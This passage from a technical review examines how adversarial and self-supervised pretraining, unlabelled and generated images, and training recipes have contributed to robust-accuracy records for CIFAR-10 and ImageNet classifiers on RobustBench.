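Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, added this attack to SimCLR. Writing v for the views in a batch and ℓ for their total loss, their best version minimises

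$$\ell(v)+\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(v+\delta)$$

The clean and attacked views share all the network's weights except those for batch normalisation, because the two views produce internal values with different averages and spreads. Sharing the batch normalisation weights too cut final robust accuracy from 52.8% to 40.1%.

A ResNet-18 was pretrained on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, then fine-tuned on the same images with TRADES. Robust accuracy was 52.8% after pretraining with an adversarial version of SimCLR, 50.0% after ordinary SimCLR, and 49.4% when fine-tuning started from random weights. Unlike in the experiments with Selfie, rotation and jigsaw, most of the gain came from the attack during pretraining. With a larger Wide ResNet-34-10, adversarial pretraining improved on random weights by 1.3 points, compared with 3.5 for the ResNet-18.

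Pretraining also made fine-tuning much faster. The ResNet-18 reached 47.4% robust accuracy on held-out images after one epoch, while the network that started from random weights needed 74 more epochs. But this count leaves out the 1,000 epochs of pretraining.

The benefit was far larger when very few images had labels. Jiang and colleagues trained a network with labels for only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, used it to guess the remaining labels, and then ran adversarial training on all the images. Robust accuracy was 50.7% with contrastive pretraining and 30.5% without it. Pretraining had raised the accuracy of the guessed labels from 37.7% to 86.7%. With 10% of the labels, pretraining raised robust accuracy by only 0.7 points.

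*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdvCL, which attacks the whole original image and uses it as a third view, because attackers at test time alter whole images, not heavily distorted crops. AdvCL also adds a view containing only fine detail, and a classification loss on pseudo-labels made by grouping similar images. With a frozen backbone and an ordinary new last layer, attacking the whole image instead of the two distorted views raised robust accuracy from 42.5% to 50.2%. After full adversarial fine-tuning, however, AdvCL was only 0.5 points ahead of Jiang and colleagues' method under AutoAttack (49.8% against 49.3%).

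In their transfer experiments, they adversarially pretrained networks on CIFAR-10, with or without labels, and then adversarially fine-tuned them on STL-10, another ten-class dataset. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 33.1% after pretraining with labels. Without labels, it was 32.5% with Jiang and colleagues' method and 34.7% with AdvCL. Pretraining on CIFAR-100 instead gave the same ranking, with 29.2%, 28.7% and 30.5% respectively. On small datasets, then, pretraining without labels can match pretraining with labels if the pretraining task is good.

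Strong distortion helps contrastive learning but makes the training images unlike the test images. DynACL, a 2023 method by Rundong Luo, Yifei Wang and Yisen Wang, therefore starts with strong distortion and gradually weakens it.

### Contrastive pretraining on ImageNet

In *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied adversarial contrastive pretraining to ImageNet-1K, which they believe nobody had done before. They estimated that training on the full dataset would take 650 hours on four GPUs, so they used subsets. Their selection method measures how far an attack moves the features of some held-out images, then picks the training batches whose updates should reduce that movement most.

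They used a Wide ResNet-28-10 and ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, as Hendrycks and colleagues had for pretraining with labels, so the two sets of results are comparable. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack after adversarial fine-tuning of all the weights.

| Pretraining on ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, clean images | 49.7% | 25.1% |
| Contrastive, attacked images, random subset | 50.1% | 25.5% |
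| Contrastive, attacked images, selected subset | 52.2% | 28.2% |
| With labels, attacked images (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 54.9% | 28.4% |

The early-stopped network of the same design, trained on CIFAR-10 alone, scored 50.8%. Label-free pretraining therefore gave about a third of the 4.1-point benefit of labelled pretraining on CIFAR-10, but it almost matched labelled pretraining on CIFAR-100. The fine-tuning recipes differed, and the labelled run used every ImageNet image, so labels may not explain the whole gap on CIFAR-10.

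Labels seem to matter more when the backbone stays frozen. When only the last layer was adversarially trained, the best network pretrained without labels had 31.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.6% for the network pretrained with labels. The 46.6% was measured with the weaker PGD-20 attack, but that is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap.

### Masked images

Masked-image pretraining suits vision transformers, which are hard to train adversarially from random weights. In the original method, the masked autoencoder (MAE), an encoder processes a random quarter of an image's patches and a small decoder reconstructs the missing ones. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, attack the visible patches but still ask for the clean image:

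$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|D(E(x+\delta))-x\|^2\right]+\lambda\, I(x+\delta,\,z)$$

E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and z = E(x + δ) are the features. The last term penalises the mutual information between the features and the attacked input, which is how much information the features contain about that input. If the image x and the perturbation δ are independent, this information splits into a part about the image and a part about the perturbation. The reconstruction task preserves the first part, so the penalty should mainly remove the second. The argument is only approximate because the attacker computes each perturbation from the image.

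Xiaoyun Xu and colleagues compared several starting points for ViT-S on ImageNet-1K, using the same images for pretraining and fine-tuning. The table shows results at 4/255 after 100 epochs of fine-tuning with a one-step attack.

| Pretraining | Clean | Robust (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 31.4% |
| With labels, clean images | 67.0% | 33.7% |
| MAE, clean images | 70.0% | 35.6% |
| MIMIR | 71.0% | 37.2% |

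Pretraining on either label-free task did better than pretraining with labels. MAE's result is a little surprising, because *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (2023) describes it as much less robust than other masked-image methods. The paper attributes this to predicting raw pixels, which draws the network towards fine detail. Adversarial fine-tuning evidently corrects much of that weakness.

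With 300 epochs of fine-tuning and a stronger training attack, MIMIR raised ViT-S to 46.1%. Singh and colleagues had reached 44.0% after equally long training, starting from weights pretrained with labels. The advantage was smaller for other networks. ViT-B reached 54.3% with MIMIR, only 0.8 points above the network that Rebuffi and colleagues trained from random weights for 300 epochs. ConvNeXt-T and Swin-L were within 0.2 points of earlier results, although Swin-L was fine-tuned for only 100 epochs instead of 300.

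On CIFAR-10, MIMIR raised the robust accuracy of ViT-S under AutoAttack from 26.2% to 53.2%. The low starting figure fits what Mo and colleagues found for transformers on small datasets. Their larger ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet with labels, reached only 50.0% on CIFAR-10. The training recipes differ, but pretraining on the target images with a suitable task can apparently help a transformer as much as pretraining on a much larger labelled dataset.

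### Weaknesses that survive fine-tuning

In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) found that leaving out labels did not always make a network more robust. They compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50s with a supervised one, all trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images without adversarial examples. They then measured each network's average accuracy on ImageNet over a range of attacks. The supervised network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 34.5%. MoCo v3, a contrastive network, fell from 74.6% to 40.5%, but SwAV, which learns by grouping images, fell to 32.6%.

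They then adapted the networks to other classification tasks, again without attacks, and ranked them by the share of accuracy each lost under attack. With frozen backbones, this ranking closely matched the ImageNet ranking (rank correlation 0.93). After full fine-tuning, the correlation fell to 0.12 for attacks tailored to each image. It stayed at 0.88 for universal perturbations, which add one fixed pattern to every image, like the one that Jiaming Zhang and colleagues made.

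Çağatan and colleagues tested only eight networks and did not test adversarial fine-tuning. Even ordinary fine-tuning largely changed how the networks ranked under tailored attacks, so robustness measured before fine-tuning probably doesn't predict well which self-supervised network will be most robust after full adversarial fine-tuning.

### The number of unlabelled images

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining dataset size most directly. They took images of CIFAR-10's ten classes from Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and used them for adversarial pretraining before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

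| Pretraining images | Robust, pretrained blocks frozen | Robust, all weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| 50,000 | 30.4% | 49.7% |
| 150,000 | 30.2% | 50.6% |

Pretraining on five times as many images added one point after full fine-tuning and almost nothing with frozen blocks, where better pretrained features should be easiest to detect. That one-point gain is weak support for Chen and colleagues' suggestion that developers could keep improving the results by adding unlabelled images. Pretraining on CIFAR-10's own images had already given between 49.6% and 51.1%.

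Fan and colleagues also found little benefit from a larger dataset, though they used it only to make pseudo-labels. With the images sorted into ten groups, robust accuracy was 50.12% when the network that grouped them had learned from ImageNet without labels, and 50.10% when it had learned from CIFAR-10.

The choice of images can matter more than these increases in number. In Xilie Xu and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the selected subset beat the random one by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on CIFAR-100. On the CIFAR datasets, training mostly on selected fifths of the images nearly matched training on all of them. But the network trained on the full set for the first 100 epochs and then on a new subset every 20 epochs, so it still learned from all the images.

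There is little evidence from collections larger than ImageNet-1K. Xiaoyun Xu and colleagues write that SimMIM, another masked-image method, did no better than starting from random weights after pretraining on ImageNet-21K. But they cite Liu and colleagues, who list SimMIM and ImageNet-21K pretraining as separate techniques, so the SimMIM network may not have used the larger collection. The ResNet-50 that gained 7.5 points from billion-scale pretraining used a semi-supervised method, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the unlabelled images.

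There is therefore good evidence for the gains from self-supervised tasks, but most of it comes from images the network would have seen anyway. Almost no studies have tested whether a larger unlabelled collection adds to these gains. A direct test would be to pretrain one ViT-B with MIMIR on ImageNet-1K and another on ImageNet-21K without its labels, for the same number of updates, and then fine-tune both on the same task.

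## How much leaderboard progress comes from pretraining scale

Pretraining scale has played very different roles in the best CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was not pretrained. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10's own images and 300 million generated ones. The highest ImageNet scores come from networks that aren't on the leaderboard, and one of them, AdvXL, was trained on a billion web images.

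The top models on RobustBench have not changed for about two years. Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still describes the method behind the top CIFAR-10 entries as the state of the art.

RobustBench lists two robust accuracies for each entry, one under AutoAttack and one under the strongest attack anyone has tried, and which model ranks first depends on which accuracy is used. MeanSparse, an operator that developers add to a finished network, raised the AutoAttack score of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.7% to 75.3%, so Bunzel lists the modified network as the most robust model. But an attack adapted to the operator cut the score to 73.1%, slightly below that of the original network. On ImageNet, MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack score of a Swin-L transformer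 from 59.6% to 62.1%, but the modified transformer's lowest known score is 58.9%. The comparisons below use the lowest known score, so MeanSparse doesn't count as progress in them.

### The CIFAR-10 record since 2018

The table lists the main improvements to the record at a radius of 8/255. It uses the leaderboard's scores, which are often lower than those in the original papers.

| Year | Network and source | Robust accuracy | Gain | Main change |
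|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Wide ResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.0% | – | Adversarial training with PGD |
| 2019 | Wide ResNet-34-10, TRADES | 53.1% | +9.0 | New loss |
| 2019 | Wide ResNet-28-10, Hendrycks and colleagues | 54.9% | +1.8 | Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet-1K |
| 2019 | Wide ResNet-28-10, Carmon and colleagues | 59.5% | +4.6 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs in robust training, no pretraining |
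| 2020 | Wide ResNet-28-10, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation* | 60.0% | +0.5 | Weight perturbation |
| 2020 | Wide ResNet-70-16, *Uncovering the Limits* | 65.9% | +5.8 | Larger network and better-tuned training |
| 2021 | Wide ResNet-70-16, *Fixing Data Augmentation* | 66.6% | +0.7 | Data augmentation |
| 2023 | Wide ResNet-70-16, *Better Diffusion Models* | 70.7% | +4.1 | 50 million generated images |
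| 2023 | Modified Wide ResNet-70-16, *Robust Principles* | 71.1% | +0.4 | Architecture |
| 2024 | Wide ResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.7% | +2.6 | 300 million generated images, larger network, more computation |

Pretraining on a larger collection appears only once, as a gain of 1.8 points, and the next record dropped it.

The biggest step, the 9.0 points for TRADES, probably came mostly from avoiding robust overfitting, which nobody had described when Mądry and colleagues trained their network. The TRADES loss probably contributed little, because *Adversarial Weight Perturbation* reports 52.6% for plain adversarial training of the same network, using weights from the best point in training.

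Many of the later steps also used larger networks. Following the Wide ResNet-28-10 alone removes that complication.

| Images beyond CIFAR-10 | How the network used them | Year | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images | Adversarial pretraining | 2019 | 54.9% |
| 500,000 unlabelled photographs | Robust training | 2019 | 59.5% |
| Extra photographs | Robust training, better tuned | 2020 | 62.8% |
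| 100 million generated images | Robust training | 2021 | 63.4% |
| 20 million images from a better generator | Robust training | 2023 | 67.3% |
| 20 million generated images | Robust training with a revised TRADES loss | 2024 | 67.7% |

Without ImageNet pretraining, the same design gained 8.2 points after 2019 and ended 12.8 points above the pretrained network. The leaderboard also lists three XCiT transformers as using extra data, presumably from ImageNet pretraining. The best of them scores 57.6%, slightly below the 58.1% of the best network trained only on CIFAR-10.

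### Half a million unlabelled photographs

In Carmon and colleagues' method, called robust self-training, an ordinary classifier gives each unlabelled photograph x̃ⱼ its most likely class, ŷⱼ, known as a pseudo-label. A new network then trains on these and the labelled images:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_{\text{rob}}(\theta,x_i,y_i)+w\sum_{j=1}^{m}L_{\text{rob}}(\theta,\tilde{x}_j,\hat{y}_j)$$

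L_rob is the TRADES loss, n is 50,000, m is 500,000, and w is the weight on the pseudo-labelled images. A wrong pseudo-label does limited damage, because the part of TRADES that rewards stable predictions doesn't use the label.

The artificial dataset of Schmidt and colleagues shows why extra training examples can help without human labels. A classifier built from one labelled point rarely makes mistakes on clean inputs, so it will label nearly all of 25 unlabelled points correctly. Averaging those points with their guessed labels then protects against attack almost as well as averaging 25 points with human labels.

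Self-training did better than pretraining while using fewer than half as many extra images. Carmon and colleagues' self-trained network scored 4.6 points higher than the ImageNet-pretrained network of the same design. Part of that lead could come from the training loss, since Hendrycks and colleagues used plain adversarial training for theirs. With weight perturbation added to both, the self-trained network's lead shrank to 2.6 points (60.0% versus 57.4%).

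The kind of images probably matters here. Carmon and colleagues chose photographs similar to CIFAR-10's, whereas most ImageNet classes have no counterpart in CIFAR-10. Self-training also uses the extra images until training ends, while pretraining uses them only before fine-tuning.

*Uncovering the Limits* gives the cleanest measure of what extra photographs add to robust training. Its Wide ResNet-70-16 scored 57.1% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.9% with them, a gain of 8.7 points.

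### Generated images

From 2021 onwards, researchers found that they could replace the extra photographs with images generated by diffusion models. These are networks that learn to remove noise from images. They make a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing a little of it at a time.

Sven Gowal and colleagues added 100 million generated images in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). Their Wide ResNet-70-16 reached 66.1%, about the same as the 65.9% that this design had reached with extra photographs. An earlier network of the same design, in *Fixing Data Augmentation*, scored 64.2% with one million generated images. Using a hundred times as many images came with a gain of only 1.9 points, although the training methods weren't identical.

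A better generator made much more difference. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Zekai Wang and colleagues reached 70.7% with the same design as Gowal and colleagues and half as many images (50 million). The smaller Wide ResNet-28-10 gained 3.9 points with a fifth as many images. Some of these gains may come from other changes in training, but the number of images can't explain them.

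Whether this counts as adding data depends on what the generator was trained on. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models* identifies the 2023 generator as a CIFAR-10 version of EDM, a widely used diffusion model. RobustBench lists both the 2021 and the 2023 networks as using no extra data, which implies that the 2021 generator was also trained only on CIFAR-10.

In that case the generated images contain no new information about the world. Everything in them comes from the same 50,000 photographs and from the assumptions built into the generator, such as which changes to a picture leave it plausible. But the classifier trains on millions of different images instead of the same 50,000 repeatedly, which makes the training set much harder to memorise.

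This argument fails if any part of the generator learned from outside photographs, so generators for larger images need to be checked separately. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models* also uses 4 million 256-by-256-pixel images from a different generator, LightningDiT.

### What a scaling law predicts for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on network size and on the number and quality of generated images. They trained eight Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million images. Three generators, run with different numbers of denoising steps, gave seven levels of image quality. The study covers 233 combinations of network and dataset.

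They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard network computes for generated and real images. A lower FID means a closer match, and zero means the two sets look the same by this measure. The seven quality levels had FIDs from 35.5 down to 1.65.

Their main formula for the loss on test images, written directly in terms of FID, is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\gamma}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\eta}$$

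N is the number of weights and D is the number of generated images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. A larger network shrinks the first term, and more images shrink the second. The third term remains however large N and D become. Better images reduce the second and third terms, so poor images limit how much scaling can help.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted most of their formula's constants on one generator's images and the two exponents for quality on three other sets. The formula then predicted the results on two sets they had left out. It fitted poorly when they included the worst images, so they also tried a more complex formula, which led to similar conclusions.

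The loss in the formula is the TRADES loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images, measured under a 40-step PGD attack. Most networks in the study saw each generated image only once, so D measures the value of new images rather than of repeated passes through old ones.

Under the formula, the network and the dataset should grow at almost the same rate if the images are good. The best number of weights grows in proportion to computation to the power 0.48, and the best number of images to the power 0.52. With 100 times as much computation, the best network is therefore about 9 times as large and the best dataset about 11 times as large.

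By this standard, the 2023 record network was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a Wide ResNet-82-8, which has 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. It reached 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the 2023 network. The new record network, which was larger and used more computation, added another 2.1 points.

They also trained one network only on generated images, and it reached 71.7%. A classifier can therefore pass the 2023 record without training directly on real photographs, though the generator still needed them.

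Further progress from scaling looks likely to take much more computation. The record run took more than 10²¹ operations. At 10²⁵ operations, with images about as good as the best ones available, the main formula predicts a loss of 0.61, and unlimited computation would lower that only to 0.56. Perfect images would instead lower it from 0.61 to 0.53 with no additional computation. The more complex formula predicts reductions of 0.08 and 0.07 for the two changes, so from that point better images and unlimited computation look about equally valuable.

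Even with perfect images, Bartoldson and colleagues expect robust accuracy to level off near 90%, about the accuracy that people in their study achieved on the same attacked images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, around a billion times as many as the record run used. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, but whatever the exact figure, most of any large further gain would have to come from better training methods and designs.

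The law has no term for pretraining because every network in the study learned only from CIFAR-10-like images, so it can't show whether pretrained weights would reduce the number of generated images a network needs. The law also covers only one family of convolutional networks and one small dataset.

### The ImageNet record

The next table does the same for ImageNet at 4/255, using the list Croce and colleagues publish with the RobustBench software. The last row, AdvXL, isn't on that list.

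| Year | Network and source | Robust accuracy | Gain | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ResNet-50, *Robustness library* | 29.2% | – | Adversarial training |
| 2020 | Wide ResNet-50-2, Salman and colleagues | 38.1% | +8.9 | Different training and a wider network |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12, *A Light Recipe* | 47.6% | +9.5 | Transformer and a training recipe to suit it |
| 2023 | Swin-L, Liu and colleagues | 59.6% | +12.0 | Tuned training and another transformer design |
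| 2023 | Swin-L, MIMIR | 59.7% | +0.1 | Masked-image pretraining on ImageNet-1K itself |
| 2024 | ViT-g/14, AdvXL | 71.0% | +11.3 | Web images, captions, larger network, longer training, larger test images |

Liu and colleagues reached 59.6% by testing many training choices separately and combining those that worked. These included data augmentation, regularisation (penalties that discourage overfitting), averaging the weights over training, and pretraining. Most of the useful choices reduced overfitting, which they describe as a severe problem in adversarial training. They also found that transformers gained much more from adversarial training than convolutional networks did. Swin was the best of those they studied, which they attribute to its hierarchical structure. This structure merges small patches into larger regions and may help the network use the overall shape of an object.

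Pretraining on more data probably contributed little to that score, since starting from ImageNet-21K weights changed the smaller Swin-B's AutoAttack score by only 0.1 points.

Networks of the same design show how much the training recipe matters. Mo and colleagues' Swin-B scores 38.3% on the leaderboard, while Liu and colleagues' Swin-B scores 56.2%. The 21.4 points between the 2020 record and Liu and colleagues' Swin-L can then be split as follows:

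- from the Wide ResNet-50-2 to Mo and colleagues' Swin-B: 0.2 points
- from that Swin-B to Liu and colleagues' Swin-B: 17.9 points
- from Swin-B to the larger Swin-L: 3.4 points

This split is misleading because it makes the design look almost irrelevant, when the new recipe might have helped a Wide ResNet much less. A redesigned Wide ResNet from 2023, for example, reached only 48.9%. The recipe and design improved together, so we can't tell from the leaderboard how much each would have achieved alone.

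The ViT-B that Rebuffi and colleagues trained from random weights is the clearest evidence that pretraining wasn't necessary. It scored 53.5%, 19.1 points above the leaderboard score of Mo and colleagues' ViT-B, which has the same basic design.

When Wang and colleagues introduced AdvXL, they linked the CIFAR-10 records to added images and the strong ImageNet results to larger models such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L. The leaderboard supports their view of CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, however, going from the base to the large size added only 3.4 points for Swin and 2.7 for ConvNeXt in Liu and colleagues' runs, far less than the change in training did.

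There have also been fewer separate advances than the number of high-ranking entries suggests. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks as of February 2025. Seven of them were Liu and colleagues' Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, the smaller versions of those two, or networks built on their weights.

### What the extra-data column leaves out

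RobustBench marks entries trained with extra data. According to Bunzel, 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 are marked, but only one of the 30 ImageNet entries is, so Bunzel calls ImageNet the "cleanest" track.

The leaderboard column uses the same mark for very different methods. It marks both Hendrycks and colleagues, who pretrained on ImageNet, and Carmon and colleagues, who added photographs to robust training. The mark also doesn't show how many images were used. A reader who took it as a measure of pretraining scale would credit pretraining with every gain from self-training.

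The leaderboard marks entries that use extra data, but it doesn't count generated images as extra. The entry that used 300 million of them is unmarked and has only a note about the images. All ten of the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 entries used generated images or build on a network that did, so hiding the marked entries still leaves networks trained on more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

The marks are also sometimes inconsistent. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has no mark, but the same network with MeanSparse has one, even though MeanSparse works on an already trained network and the note beside the entry mentions no additional images.

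The ImageNet leaderboard reasonably doesn't count standard ImageNet-1K weights as extra data, since they add no images, but they raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points in Singh and colleagues' 50-epoch runs. The extra-data column also doesn't record differences in computation or test resolution. Testing a ConvNeXt-L at 336 pixels instead of 224 added 1.7 points, more than the gap between the leaderboard's first and fifth ImageNet entries.

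### An estimate for each benchmark

On CIFAR-10, the record rose by 29.7 points, from 44.0% to 73.7%. The network that holds the current record was not pretrained on a larger dataset, so none of its score comes from such pretraining. Over the record's history, pretraining accounts for one step of 1.8 points, or 6% of the total rise. A more generous estimate would be 13%, based on the lead of at most about four points that Hendrycks and colleagues' network kept over well-trained baselines of similar size.

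The rest can be divided roughly in two:

- The best network trained on CIFAR-10 alone scores 58.1%. Better training methods and designs therefore account for 58.1 − 44.0 = 14.1 points, or 47%.
- The step from there to the record is 73.7 − 58.1 = 15.6 points, or 53%. This is the most that generated images could account for.

The 53% is an upper limit because the record runs used a larger network and far more computation as well as more images, and how much each contributed is unknown. A larger network alone would probably not have closed the gap, since the best Wide ResNet-70-16 trained only on CIFAR-10 scores 57.6%.

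On ImageNet, how much progress comes from pretraining scale depends on whether AdvXL is counted. The leaderboard's own record rose by 30.5 points, from 29.2% to 59.7%. If the extra-data column is accurate for the leading entries, none of that gain came from a larger pretraining dataset.

Including AdvXL, the total rise is 71.0 − 29.2 = 41.8 points, of which AdvXL adds 11.3. About 1.7 of those 11.3 points may come from larger test images, and up to 1.2 from the final increase in network size. Subtracting both leaves 11.3 − 1.7 − 1.2 = 8.4 points, or 20% of the total rise, for web-scale pretraining as a whole, including longer training, captions and the remaining difference in network size.

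More distinct images alone could account for a much smaller share. In the only AdvXL comparison that changed just the image collection, ImageNet-21K added 1.1 points, which would be 3% of the total rise. The share for a billion images is probably higher, because ImageNet-21K is only a hundredth as large and the training run was short. A reasonable range for ImageNet is therefore 3% to 20%. The true figure depends mostly on how much of AdvXL's gain came from longer training and from captions.

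The 71.5% that Wu and colleagues reached with synthetic images is just as hard to attribute. If their generator was trained on a large collection of photographs, part of their gain would also come from data scale, although no leaderboard column would show it.
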